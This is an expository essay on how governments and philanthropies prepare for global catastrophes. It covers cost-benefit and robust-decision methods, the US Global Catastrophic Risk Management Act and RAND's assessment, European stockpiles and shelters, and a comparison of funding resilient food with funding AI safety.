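The benefits of averting several catastrophes add up, while the costs multiply. Martin and Pindyck applied this rule to rough figures for seven threats, among them a severe virus, nuclear terrorism, climate change and earthquakes. With η = 2, it was best to avert all but climate change and earthquakes. With η = 4, it was best to avert climate change too, but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. They stress that the inputs are speculative, and the result seems too sensitive to η to serve as a ranking.

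The effect also depends on very large costs. Shulman and Thornley's programme would cost about $40 billion a year, a little over 0.1 per cent of American output, and the ordinary rule works well enough at that scale. The effect would matter for a government that tried to avert every conceivable catastrophe completely.

Martin and Pindyck's rule requires a full list of threats, with a probability, a size and a cost for each, so it can't be used to calculate how much to spend on a threat nobody has named. It does suggest that averting known catastrophes is worth more if an unknown one may make people poorer later, as the rise from 33% to 40% illustrates. It also suggests an advantage to a measure that works against several threats, which has to be paid for only once. If a single measure averted both catastrophes in the example for 35%, people would have 0.65 in both periods and a well-being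 of −3.08, better than any row in the table.

### Choosing a plan that does tolerably well

Robust decision making is a method for choosing without first agreeing on probabilities. Researchers at RAND developed it for long-term planning. Analysts test each plan against many scenarios and revise it after finding those in which it does badly. They look for a plan that does tolerably well in most scenarios, even if another plan would be best in any one. They often compare plans by regret, the difference between what a plan achieves in a scenario and what the best plan would have achieved.

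Suppose a government can spend a fixed budget on vaccines, on food, or on some of each. The table shows the share of deaths each plan would prevent, with invented numbers:

| Plan | Pandemic | Dark sky | Long power failure | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines only | 60% | 0% | 0% | 50 points |
| Food only | 5% | 50% | 30% | 55 points |
| Half on each | 40% | 35% | 20% | 20 points |

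The mixed plan is not the best in any single scenario, but it is never more than 20 points behind the best plan. If the other two scenarios are equally likely, it prevents the most deaths on average when the chance that the catastrophe is a pandemic is between about 26% and 58%. So people who disagree considerably about the probabilities could still agree on the plan.

The choice of scenarios can decide the result, though. If someone adds a fourth scenario, in which a bunker would save everyone and vaccines and food would save nobody, the mixed plan's largest regret rises to 100 points. Spending everything on bunkers would have a largest regret of only 60 points, even if it saved nobody in the other three scenarios. A planner who minimised the largest regret would therefore build bunkers. To prevent this, planners have to leave out scenarios they find too far-fetched, which requires a judgement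 about probability.

### Invented probabilities and other uses for the money

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis is open to the same abuse. Eight billion lives at $10 million each come to $80 quadrillion, so anyone who claims a one-in-a-million chance of extinction can argue for spending $80 billion to remove it. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal analysis of the fear that a particle collider might create a black hole, does a similar calculation at $5 million a life, with a result that looks extremely unfavourable to colliders. The American judge Richard Posner had adjusted the value of a life for very small probabilities. *The Black Hole Case* rejects this adjustment, arguing that a life is worth the same however likely it is to end.

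Counting future lives makes the problem worse. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent calculated that it could multiply the loss from destroying the Earth by about ten million, though he called this step controversial. Someone who accepted it could ask for the same $80 billion based on a one in ten trillion chance of destruction. Philosophers call this kind of argument Pascal's mugging.

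A better response is to ask what supports a small probability. Ignoring all small probabilities would be a mistake, since the statistical-life method exists to deal with small risks. But if nothing supports an estimate, someone else can invent an equally small chance that the programme itself will cause the disaster, and the two cancel out. The estimate for pandemics like COVID-19 is supported because such pandemics have happened. Ord's estimates are less clearly supported, though they draw on near misses and trends as well as opinion. A call to prepare for something unspecified has the weakest support, because nobody can check the probability of an event without knowing what it is.

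Money for general readiness could instead go to dangers that people already understand. About 41,000 people a year have died on American roads over the past decade. If $3.3 billion of road improvements prevented 1% of a single year's deaths, they would save about 410 people, compared with an average of 330 for the programme at the start of this section, and officials could count the results. A government could in principle fund both, since each is worth its cost, but budgets and staff are limited. The objection is therefore serious, though it is weaker against preparations that also help in ordinary emergencies, such as spare hospital capacity.

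Finding out which threat is real may be a better use of the money than another stockpile. Suppose that, in the example of vaccines and food, the chance of a pandemic is 40% and the chance of each of the other catastrophes is 30%. The mixed plan then prevents 32.5% of deaths on average. A government that learned in time which catastrophe was coming could choose the best plan for it and prevent 48% on average. Even if paying for the research made every plan a fifth less effective, the average would still be about 38%.

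Real research rarely gives that much certainty, and it is worth nothing if it arrives after the money is spent or if the government would have bought the same things anyway. Weitzman's argument also implies that more data will do little to establish how likely the very worst outcomes are. Monitoring for signs that a catastrophe has begun is a less ambitious goal, but it can still change what people do. Shulman and Thornley's list includes a Nucleic Acid Observatory, which would check rivers and wastewater for any biological agent that was becoming more common, so it could be built without knowing which pathogen to look for. A network covering the United States would cost an estimated $18.4 billion to set up and $10.4 billion a year to run.

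## Government plans: what the documents require and what has been built

Many governments have plans for catastrophes, and a few also have warehouses and bunkers. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 covers more threats than most of these plans because Congress wrote it for the whole range of global catastrophes. It also sets out the steps officials should take to turn a list of threats into a tested plan, which shows where that process can stall.

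### What the American Act requires

The Act is in sections 821 to 825 of Title 6 of the U.S. Code. It requires officials to assess the threats, write a strategy, test it in an exercise and tell Congress what they learned. A threat qualifies if it could cause the "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure", even if it wouldn't harm civilisation as a whole, so a long nationwide blackout would count.

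The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates federal help after disasters, lead the assessment. They must work with senior officials across the government, including the Treasury, NASA and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Secretary had to send a first report to four congressional committees by 23 December 2023, and must send another every ten years. Each report must include experts' estimates of the combined risk over the next 30 years, a list of threats, including very unlikely ones, and a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall over the next ten years.

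The strategy goes into an annex to each Federal Interagency Operational Plan. These plans describe how federal agencies divide the work in an emergency. FEMA lists four, covering prevention, protection, mitigation, and response and recovery. The annex must explain how the government would meet people's basic needs, when it would issue alerts, how it would increase supplies of essential goods, and which legal powers it would use. It must also promote "non-reliance on government relief", so a general call to be prepared is part of the strategy.

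In most American disasters, a town asks its state for help, and the state asks the federal government. U.S. Code section 824 requires planners to assume that most of this help is unavailable. Transport, communications, energy, health care and water may all have failed, state and local governments may barely function, and the armed forces may be fighting a war or otherwise unable to assist. These assumptions are realistic for a global catastrophe, and they make the strategy very hard to write.

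The Act sets no date for the annex. The exercise is due within a year of the annex, and the final report to Congress within a year of the exercise, so neither deadline starts to run until someone writes the annex. The original bill, the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), would have required the President to deliver the strategy within a year, to set up a permanent committee on these risks within 90 days, and to report on whether the government itself could keep working through a catastrophe. The final law contains none of these requirements. Section 825 gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports, and the sections that set out the duties provide no money for them.

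### What RAND found

The Department of Homeland Security and FEMA asked RAND for the *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis et al., 2024). Willis and colleagues reviewed unclassified research on six threats. For each, they asked how it could unfold, what harm it would do, how good the evidence is, whether the risk is changing, and what anyone could do about it. The harms they considered were deaths, damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and the loss of human capabilities such as health or control over one's surroundings. Deaths alone seemed too narrow a measure, since an event that kills few people could still bring society to a halt.

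Congress had asked for probabilities, but Willis and colleagues did not make them the centre of their work. They argued that the evidence for several threats is too sparse, and that polling experts would not fix this for threats that are new or poorly understood. They also thought that ranking such different threats by a single number would hide more than it revealed. Their main findings were as follows:

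| Threat | Likelihood | Evidence | Risk over the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet | About 3 km wide: once in 10 million years. About 30 m wide: once a century | Geological record and telescope observations | Steady or falling |
| Supervolcano | Once in about 15,000 years | Clear that eruptions happen, less clear when, where and with what global effects | Steady or falling |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so | Rising |
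| Severe pandemic | Natural pandemics likely to become more frequent | Strong for natural pandemics, weak for laboratory accidents and engineered pathogens | Rising |
| Severe climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for near-term temperatures, weaker for tipping points | Rising |
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Apparently rising, by an unknown amount |

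Over the 30 years Congress asked about, these figures imply about a 0.2% chance of a supervolcanic eruption and about a three-in-a-million chance of a 3 km asteroid impact. The range for nuclear war is so wide that a total that included it would mean little. Willis and colleagues seem right not to have centred the assessment on such a total, although this leaves Congress without something it asked for.

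They also looked for ways to make each event less likely, to interrupt it, to reduce its effects and to recover from it. They knew of no credible way to prevent a supervolcanic eruption. For AI, they marked response and recovery as "not applicable" because the pathways and outcomes are so uncertain. Leaving out response and recovery is hard to reconcile with the Act's all-hazards strategy, since people without power and water need much the same relief whatever caused the failure.

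### What officials have done since

The RAND assessment is the clearest public result of the Act so far. It appeared after the December 2023 deadline, and it does not necessarily reflect the Department's official views. Willis and colleagues described it as useful for FEMA's response to the Act, so it may not be the report that the Secretary had to send Congress. There appears to be no public record that the Secretary has sent one.

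There is no public sign of the annex either. In March 2025, FEMA listed annexes or similar plans for food and agriculture, power cuts, oil and chemical spills, nuclear and radiological incidents, biological incidents, evacuations and space weather, but none for a global catastrophe. FEMA may have written one since, or it may be secret, because FEMA keeps some of its plans off public systems. The existing annexes would be useful in some global catastrophes, but the all-hazards strategy was meant to supplement separate plans for each hazard.

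There is also no evidence of the exercise. The Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* (2026) describes the large exercises that FEMA runs every two years. The 2024 exercise simulated a hurricane in Hawaii, and the 2026 exercise, which will continue into 2027, simulates damage from terrorist cyberattacks. Neither description mentions the Act's strategy.

### Moving preparedness to the states

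While this work was outstanding, the Trump administration began shifting responsibility for disasters away from Washington. An executive order of March 2025 declared that states, local governments and even individuals are best placed to manage preparedness. In May 2026 the FEMA Review Council, a 12-member panel appointed by President Trump, approved a report with the same aim. Its proposals would put far more responsibility for preparedness, response and recovery on states, tribes and territories, according to the CBS News article *Trump-appointed FEMA Review Council proposes major redesign of federal disaster response role*.

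A state normally qualifies for federal money once a disaster's damage reaches a set amount per resident, and one of the Council's proposals is to raise that amount by more than half. If the threshold were $2 per resident, to use an invented figure, a state of five million people would qualify at $10 million of damage now and at over $15 million under the proposal. WSKG's *A Trump council recommends overhauling FEMA. Here are 3 key changes* (2026) reports the Council's count that 29% of the disasters declared between 2012 and 2025 would not have met the higher threshold. Dominik Lett of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours market-based policies, told reporters that a higher threshold would encourage states to do more for themselves. Many state emergency officials answer that they lack the staff and money to do so.

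FEMA is also shrinking. An earlier draft of the Council's report proposed halving the agency's workforce by cutting more than 12,000 posts, and about 2,000 employees had left by February 2026, according to NPR's *3 big changes are proposed for FEMA* (2026). The final report also calls for fewer staff. According to the Congressional Research Service, it does not discuss the future of federal funding for work that reduces damage before a disaster.

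These are recommendations, and many of them would need legislation. They are aimed at floods, storms and fires, where a state that runs its own recovery may well do it faster. Stronger states could help in a global catastrophe too, because fifty separate emergency services are harder to disable than one headquarters. But the states might have no crews or supplies to lend each other, so the federal government would have to hold national reserves and decide who gets them first. A smaller FEMA has fewer people to plan for that.

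### How a national risk register works

The same executive order called for an American National Risk Register. Britain has published a register since 2008, as the public version of a classified assessment. The January 2025 edition covers nearly 90 risks, from heatwaves to attacks on infrastructure, and the register's method is a good example of how governments compare such different emergencies.

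For each risk, officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst version they consider plausible after discarding highly unlikely ones. They then estimate how likely it is to happen within five years, or within two years for deliberate attacks. They score its impact from 1 to 5, taking into account deaths, injuries, economic cost and disruption to services, and plot likelihood against impact on a grid.

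In the 2023 edition's pandemic scenario, half the British population falls ill and 2.5% of those people, or about 840,000, die. Officials put the scenario's likelihood at between 5% and 25% and gave it the highest impact score. A hospital manager can use the scenario to estimate how many beds and staff would be needed, and its position on the grid helps to justify paying for them.

The grid is much less informative about global catastrophes. The highest impact score starts at around a thousand deaths, so a pandemic that killed 840,000 people in Britain and one that killed everybody would get the same score. The lowest likelihood band covers everything below 0.2% in five years. RAND puts the chance of a supervolcanic eruption in five years at about 0.03%, and of a 3 km asteroid strike at about 0.00005%. Both would go in the same square, even though the eruption is hundreds of times more likely.

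In practice, such events may not appear on the grid at all, since a reasonable worst case leaves out the least likely versions of each risk. Leaving them out is sensible when deciding how many ambulances to buy, but if the severity of a threat has a fat tail, the omitted versions may account for most of the expected harm.

New threats are difficult because officials have no past cases to estimate their likelihood from, and slow threats are difficult because they have no clear starting date. The British government calls slow threats chronic risks and now covers them in a separate analysis, published in July 2025. The 2023 register had already classed AI as a chronic risk, a category that suits a gradual loss of jobs or trust better than a sudden loss of control.

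A register is also only as good as the assessment behind it. FEMA already runs a National Risk Index, which scores American communities for natural hazards. *Disaster Risk* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor, found that FEMA had only partially followed leading practices for risk assessment in developing and maintaining the index.

### The British and European plans of 2025

A register does not set out who will do what, so governments also need a plan. The British government published its Resilience Action Plan in July 2025. It aims to keep assessing how resilient the country is, help the whole of society prepare, and strengthen the public bodies that handle emergencies. Some of this has funding, including more than £1 billion for laboratories that work on dangerous animal diseases. Other parts depend on businesses and households that the government can only encourage.

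The European Commission's Preparedness Union Strategy of March 2025 takes an explicitly all-hazards approach and contains 30 main actions. The Commission wants minimum standards of preparedness for essential services such as hospitals and telecommunications, a crisis hub to coordinate its own departments, larger European stockpiles, and households that can manage on their own for at least 72 hours. But the strategy is not a law, and national governments keep most of the responsibility for protecting their populations. Later budgets, contracts and legislation are better evidence of whether it has changed anything than the number of actions.

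### Stocks and shelters that exist

Finland and Switzerland kept up much of their physical preparation after the Cold War, while some of their neighbours dismantled theirs. Norway closed its state grain stores in 2003 and began to rebuild them in 2024, when the government signed contracts with private companies to hold grain. The main official figures from the past few years are:

| Country | What it has | Size | Main use |
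|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Emergency grain stocks | About nine months of normal consumption | Failed harvest, blocked imports |
| Finland | Civil defence shelters | About 50,500, with 4.8 million places | Bombing, fallout, chemical releases |
| Switzerland | Compulsory stocks of bread grain | About four months of normal consumption | Blocked imports |
| Switzerland | Civil defence shelters | About 370,000, with some 9 million places | Bombing, fallout |
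| Norway | Grain reserve, still growing | Target of three months of consumption by 2029 | Failed harvest, blocked imports |

Switzerland has roughly one shelter place for every resident. Finland has places for about 85% of its people, most of them in cities, because the law requires shelters in large buildings. Building owners must be able to make a shelter ready within 72 hours, which is fast enough if tension builds over weeks but too slow for a surprise attack.

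The shelters would be most useful for hours or days. Radiation from nuclear fallout drops about a hundredfold between the first hour and the end of the second day, so people who stay inside during that period avoid most of the dose. But shelters do little against hunger, and a crowded basement would be one of the worst places to be in a pandemic.

The grain would last longer, but perhaps less than nine months. The stock covers nine months of normal grain consumption, and people normally eat many other things. If grain normally supplied a third of their energy and everything else ran out, the stock would feed them for about three months. If other food remained available and the government rationed grain to half the normal amount, it would last a year and a half. So Finland could probably get through one failed harvest, especially if it could still import some food. A dark sky that lasted several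 years would exhaust the stock, although even a few months of grain would give farmers and factories time to start producing resilient food.

Finland and Switzerland planned for war and interrupted trade, not the end of civilisation, but their stocks are still the best evidence that a rich country can maintain large, general-purpose preparations for decades. Most other countries are far from doing this. A country without a grain reserve depends on whatever shops, mills and farms hold when the emergency starts.

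### Plans that mainly reassure

The sociologist Lee Clarke argued in *Mission Improbable* (1999) that many plans for very large disasters could not work and that their real function was to persuade people that someone was in control. He called these plans "fantasy documents" and argued that organisations write them when the public or a regulator demands proof of readiness for something nobody knows how to manage.

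Clarke's cases included American plans to evacuate cities before a nuclear war and plans for cleaning up a major oil spill in Alaska. Under the pipeline company's plan, equipment was due at the scene of a spill within about five hours. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, the company's barge was out of service for repairs, and the equipment took more than twice as long to arrive. Clarke also studied the Shoreham nuclear power station on Long Island, whose owner needed an evacuation plan to get a licence. Its planners based the plan on evacuations before storms and other familiar emergencies. Local officials doubted that people would behave the same way around radiation and refused to take part, and the station never went into commercial operation.

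The comparison with familiar emergencies is the most useful part of Clarke's argument for judging plans for global catastrophes. The comparison misleads when a plan depends on something that would be different in a larger disaster, such as help from an unaffected region. By this standard, the American Act is better than many plans, since it requires officials to assume that the usual help won't come. Officials could still produce a fantasy document if they wrote the annex without finding out who could deliver food under those conditions.

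Defenders of planning reply that the work of writing a plan is useful, as well as the document. People who have written a plan together know whom to phone and which agency has the legal power to act, and they may have found that two hospitals rely on the same fuel supplier. FEMA similarly says of its own plans that work between agencies reveals how essential services depend on one another. This is a good reason to plan even for events that nobody can fully manage.

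The reply has limits. When staff leave, the relationships are lost unless their successors rebuild them, and a consultant who writes a plan alone creates few relationships. Good working relationships also can't make up for a missing barge. Clarke's criticism and the reply are compatible if planners are honest about what a plan can do, but a government that announces a plan to calm the public has little reason to admit the plan's limits.

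### How to recognise a usable plan

Readers can't test a national plan themselves, but they can check whether it has someone responsible for it, a budget, a defined trigger for action, stockpiled supplies and a record of rehearsals. The table applies these checks to the catastrophe strategy that the American Act requires.

| Sign | What to look for | The American strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | A named official who must act and can be held to account | The Secretary of Homeland Security, working with FEMA and many other bodies |
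| Budget | Money set aside for this purpose, renewed each year | None in the Act |
| Trigger | A measurable event that starts a stated action | Alerts "during periods of elevated threat", without a definition of the threat level |
| Stock | Quantities, locations and expiry dates | "Efforts to enhance" the supply of essential goods, without quantities |
| Rehearsal | A recent exercise, with published faults and repairs | One exercise, due within a year of the annex, with no public record of it |

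The details of a working plan might legitimately be secret, and the annex could fill in some of what the Act leaves open. But a good annex would not fix two gaps in the Act itself, which provides no budget and sets no deadline for the annex.

A responsible agency, funding and a measurable target are easier to find in a plan for one resource than in a general strategy. In Finland, for example, an agency manages the grain stock, a levy on energy pays for it, and the target is set in months of consumption. A general strategy can meet the same standard if it is divided into tasks of that size and states how large an emergency each task could handle.

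## How philanthropy prepares: choosing causes and what the money bought

A government usually needs a law, a budget and an agency before it can stockpile grain or build a monitoring network. Private donors need none of these, and can pay people to work on a threat that no official is responsible for. But even the largest donors have far less money than a rich country's government, so they mostly pay for research, advocacy and prototypes, and hope that someone with a bigger budget will take over whatever works.

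### How donors choose

Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, looks for causes that are important, neglected and tractable. Important problems affect many people or affect people severely, neglected ones get little money or attention from others, and tractable ones are those where extra money could achieve a lot.

Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* compares cancer with tuberculosis. Cancer kills about eight times as many people but gets about a hundred times as much research funding, over $80 billion a year against $800 million. An extra $8 million would increase tuberculosis research funding by 1% and cancer research funding by only 0.01%. If the two diseases were equally tractable, so that a 1% increase prevented the same share of deaths from either, the $8 million would save about twelve times as many lives if spent on tuberculosis.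 If a 1% increase prevented twenty times as large a share of deaths from cancer as from tuberculosis, cancer research would be the better choice.

Donors also have to guess the importance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Even so, over the past decade Coefficient Giving has come to give more weight to importance and somewhat less to tractability, because problems that look hopeless sometimes become manageable a few years later.

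Coefficient Giving's staff have looked at hundreds of causes since 2012, from traffic safety to geomagnetic storms. They start with interviews and background reading. If a cause looks promising, they write a full literature review and sometimes make a few trial grants. The organization waits to enter some fields until it finds the right person to lead the work, so the attention a threat gets can depend on who is available to hire.

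The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, had six judges for its main track in 2025 and three for each of two specialised tracks, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. The judges estimated how much good each applicant could do with the money, and software averaged their answers with equal weight to produce a further set of recommendations. An applicant who fails to convince one judge may still convince another, though judges who know the same people and read the same research can share blind spots.

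### Acting before officials can

Donors can start early. Coefficient Giving began making AI safety grants in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT launched, and began working on biosecurity five years before COVID-19, according to its *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*. Donors can also move quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, an update from the second half of 2026, describes a $10 million grant that staff approved 12 days after the first conversation. The grant was to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

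Private money can also pay for conversations that governments find awkward. Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs give to charity, runs a Global Catastrophic Risks Fund. In 2025 the fund gave $250,000 for a dialogue on AI among experts from the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The other three governments have no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan, so an unofficial host has an advantage.

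However, donors can't quarantine a city or order a factory to start making food, and few could pay for a full-scale preparation.

### Pledges, commitments and grants

Funders' totals are hard to compare because funders count money at different stages. Coefficient Giving's update gives commitments, which is money promised to grantees that may take years to pay out. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes recommended grants, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* adds up those for 89 organisations. Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* gives the sums its fund has granted. The largest figure by far is a pledge from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the AI company OpenAI.

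| Funder and purpose | Amount | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety and security | $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025, over $1 billion expected in 2026 | Commitments |
| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity | $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025, over $150 million in part of 2026 | Commitments |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, all causes | About $34 million in 2025, some 86% of it for AI and 7% for biology | Recommendations |
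| Founders Pledge, Global Catastrophic Risks Fund | $1.7 million in 2025, $3.6 million in all | Grants made |
| OpenAI Foundation, curing diseases and AI resilience | $25 billion | Pledge |
| OpenAI Foundation, community groups and other organisations | $50 million by mid-2026 | Grants awarded |

Coefficient Giving also has a fund for catastrophic risks outside AI and biology. The fund's page in March 2026 listed more than 250 grants worth over $400 million, according to a copy on Longterm Wiki.

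AI safety funding has grown abruptly. In March, Alexander Berger warned in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. In August alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety and security, slightly more than in all of 2025. One grant of $160 million went to Resolution, a new organisation that will research alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Large grants let researchers hire and plan, but quick decisions leave less time to discover that a project is a bad idea.

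The field also depends on very few donors. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, but only a little over $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Longview Philanthropy, another adviser to donors, directed just over $50 million that year, according to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. If Good Ventures stopped funding the field, none of the other established funders could easily replace it.

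This has happened on a smaller scale. The cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues financed the FTX Future Fund, which started in early 2022 and had committed about $160 million by September. His exchange, FTX, went bankrupt in November. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. Some groups had made plans that relied on money they never received.

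*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* reports that the Long-Term Future Fund is closing after making more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million. The fund's identity had become closely tied to the people who ran it. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, started with about $1 million.

Founders Pledge has the opposite problem, having granted about a third of the $10.9 million its fund had received by the end of 2025. Much of the money had arrived late in the year, and Founders Pledge wants to keep some available for sudden crises, which is reasonable for a catastrophe fund. It has also joined other donors in a consortium on nuclear risk, so that projects rely less on any one donor. The consortium received nearly 500 applications in its first call for proposals and chose 12 to share $5.44 million.

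### The OpenAI Foundation and "AI resilience"

The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion covers two programmes, one for curing diseases and one for AI resilience. The foundation describes AI resilience as practical technical work to increase AI's benefits and reduce its risks. Such work is much broader than surviving a catastrophe that has already spread, and could include preventing one.

In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience and community programmes. *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion* (Beaty, 2026) also reported this as a pledge. It is unclear how much of the money had reached AI resilience projects by late 2026. The foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes grants from a different programme. The foundation gave $40.5 million to 208 American community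 organisations in December 2025 and later announced another $9.5 million, partly for health projects. These grants may be worthwhile, but they shouldn't count as preparation for an AI catastrophe.

Even if the foundation pays the full amount, it has a conflict of interest because much of its wealth is its stake in OpenAI. A grantee who concluded that OpenAI should delay a product would threaten the value of the endowment that pays for the research. The money can still be useful. AI companies and their shareholders can afford to fund safety work, and a sensor that detects a new virus works equally well whoever paid for it. The risk is greatest when grantees judge the donor's own products. Grants that the donor can't withdraw and a guaranteed right to publish would reduce that risk.

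The conflict may become more common. Coefficient Giving expects the AI boom to produce many new donors, whose wealth would depend on the same companies. A crash in AI shares could shrink many safety budgets at once.

### From grant to product

The clearest result so far is trained people. In 2019 Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a student side project to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The project became MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), whose first cohort had five fellows. It now trains several cohorts a year, each with around 100 people, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time on AI safety and security. Some of them would probably have entered the field anyway, and the figure doesn't measure whether their work makes AI safer. Still, hundreds of people now have relevant training, which a government couldn't arrange in the week after an emergency.

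Donors have also paid for physical technology. Open Philanthropy gave SecureBio, a non-profit research group, $570,000 for a project on early warning of new pathogens and another $1.42 million over three years for wider biosecurity research. SecureBio and its university partners now read all the genetic material in wastewater samples from several American cities. Setting up the national network that Shulman and Thornley favour would cost an estimated sum about 30,000 times as large as the early-warning grant, so the result is a working prototype, and most of the country still lacks this kind of warning.

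Protective equipment is further from completion. Coefficient Giving's plan against engineered pandemics has four parts: respirators, buildings where diseases spread less easily, detection of unknown pathogens, and rapid development of medicines and vaccines. Reusable respirators already exist, and the grants are meant to make protection cheap and common enough for health staff and other essential workers. Success depends on how many of those workers would have a respirator when an outbreak began, and grant totals are a poor guide to that number.

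Advocacy can achieve more per dollar than equipment, because a small grant may influence a public budget. According to Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community*, its donors helped launch Global Shield, which presses governments to adopt all-hazards policies on catastrophic risk. The effect of advocacy is hard to measure, since officials rarely say whose advice changed their minds. A successful campaign may also produce a law like the American Act of 2022, which created duties but no budget for them.

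Founders Pledge also calls its approach all-hazards, but none of its ten grants in 2025 paid for food, shelter or medical supplies. Six supported diplomatic dialogues, mostly on AI or nuclear weapons, and others supported journalism, teaching and a government placement. The largest grant, of $400,000, paid for research on how to end a nuclear war after it has started, which gets much less attention than how to prevent one. This is a sensible way to spend $1.7 million, because that sum would buy very little grain, but it leaves most of the work on resilience to others.

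The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) works on resilience by studying how to feed people if the sky goes dark. By 2022 the world had spent less than $1 million on this kind of direct preparation, mostly in the form of volunteers' time at ALLFED. The work had produced about a dozen papers and a few people who could explain the options to governments in an emergency. ALLFED's co-founder David Denkenberger argues that this work is one of the best uses of a donor's money.

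### Comparing food with AI safety

Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, tried to calculate whether a donor's money does more good in resilient food or in AI safety. They measured both against humanity's long-term potential, meaning everything of value that people and their descendants might still achieve. For the research and planning that would let the world produce resilient food in a nuclear war, the core of the calculation is

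benefit = annual chance of war × years the work stays useful × share of potential lost × share of that loss averted

They built two versions. One relies partly on a survey of catastrophe researchers, and the other on the estimates of Anders Sandberg, one of the four authors. The average inputs were:

| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of full-scale nuclear war, per year | 0.6% | 0.5% |
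| Years the work stays useful | 20 | 75 |
| Share of long-term potential lost | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss averted | 30% | 20% |
| Cost | $80 million | $40 million |

The survey version's averages multiply to a benefit of about 1.5% of humanity's potential, and Sandberg's multiply to about 0.5% for half the cost. Denkenberger and colleagues then subtracted a little in case a food plan encouraged countries to keep larger nuclear arsenals, and added the benefit in smaller disasters that would cut world food production by about a tenth.

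For AI safety, the estimate assumed that about 500 researchers would be working on the problem when dangerous systems arrived, and that doubling the total work would avert 3% of the bad outcomes. It also assumed that adding one researcher would cost about $6 million over a career and would draw others into the field. It multiplied the effect by the chance of an AI catastrophe, which was roughly 5% on average under its inputs.

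None of these numbers is known, so they gave each one a range. A computer picked a value from every range, compared the two causes, and repeated this up to 32,000 times. The table shows how much more good resilient food did per dollar on average, and the share of trials in which it did more good than the other cause.

| Money for resilient food | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
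| The next dollar, as of 2022 | 400 times as much, ahead in 98% | 100 times as much, ahead in 99% |
| Average over $100 million | 20 times as much, ahead in 92% | 10 times as much, ahead in 97% |
| The 100 millionth dollar | 6 times as much, ahead in 84% | 4 times as much, ahead in 93% |

The advantage shrinks because the model assumes that each doubling of the money does the same amount of good, so going from $1 million to $2 million helps as much as going from $50 million to $100 million. Food comes out ahead mainly because so few people had worked on it, even though the model treats AI as the more important problem.

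The percentages show how often food came out as the better cause when the inputs were drawn from the chosen ranges, not the probability that it is the better cause. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* acknowledges in its abstract that uncertainty about the model and theory greatly reduces confidence in the result. The survey is especially weak because only 8 of 32 researchers replied, and they included two of the paper's authors and four people affiliated with ALLFED.

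The two versions also differ greatly. The survey's estimate of the average loss of long-term potential from the smaller food disasters was 13%, while Sandberg's was 0.03%, more than 400 times lower. Their overall results are similar partly because Sandberg assumed the work would stay useful for much longer, which offsets his lower estimates of harm.

Denkenberger and colleagues call the conclusion robust because it reverses only when the three to five most important inputs are all set to their pessimistic ends. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because someone who is too optimistic about resilient food is likely to be too optimistic about several of those inputs at once.

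How long the food preparations would stay useful may now matter most. Denkenberger and colleagues accept that very advanced AI would end that period early, either by destroying humanity or by providing better technology. If that happens in five years and the other assumptions stay the same, the 100 millionth dollar for food would do about 1.5 times as much good as a dollar for AI safety in the survey version, and only about 0.3 times as much in Sandberg's. The next dollar for food would still do about 100 times as much good in the survey version and about 7 times as much in Sandberg's. So the case for spending a first few million dollars is considerably stronger than the case for funding the full programme.

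Funding for AI safety has also grown. Denkenberger and colleagues put it at about $10 million a year, but compared AI safety with food as if donors had already spent $3 billion on AI safety, which seemed generous to it at the time. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, so total spending could pass $3 billion within a few years. Further money for AI safety would then buy less, unless AI is also more dangerous than the model assumes.

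Donors who care only about people now alive can compare causes by the cost of saving a life. Denkenberger and colleagues cite estimates that preparing for the smaller food disasters would save a life for $0.20 to $400, AI safety for $16 to $12,000, and the global health charities that the evaluator GiveWell studies for $900 to $7,000. The low end for food comes from earlier work by some of the same researchers, so it needs an independent check.

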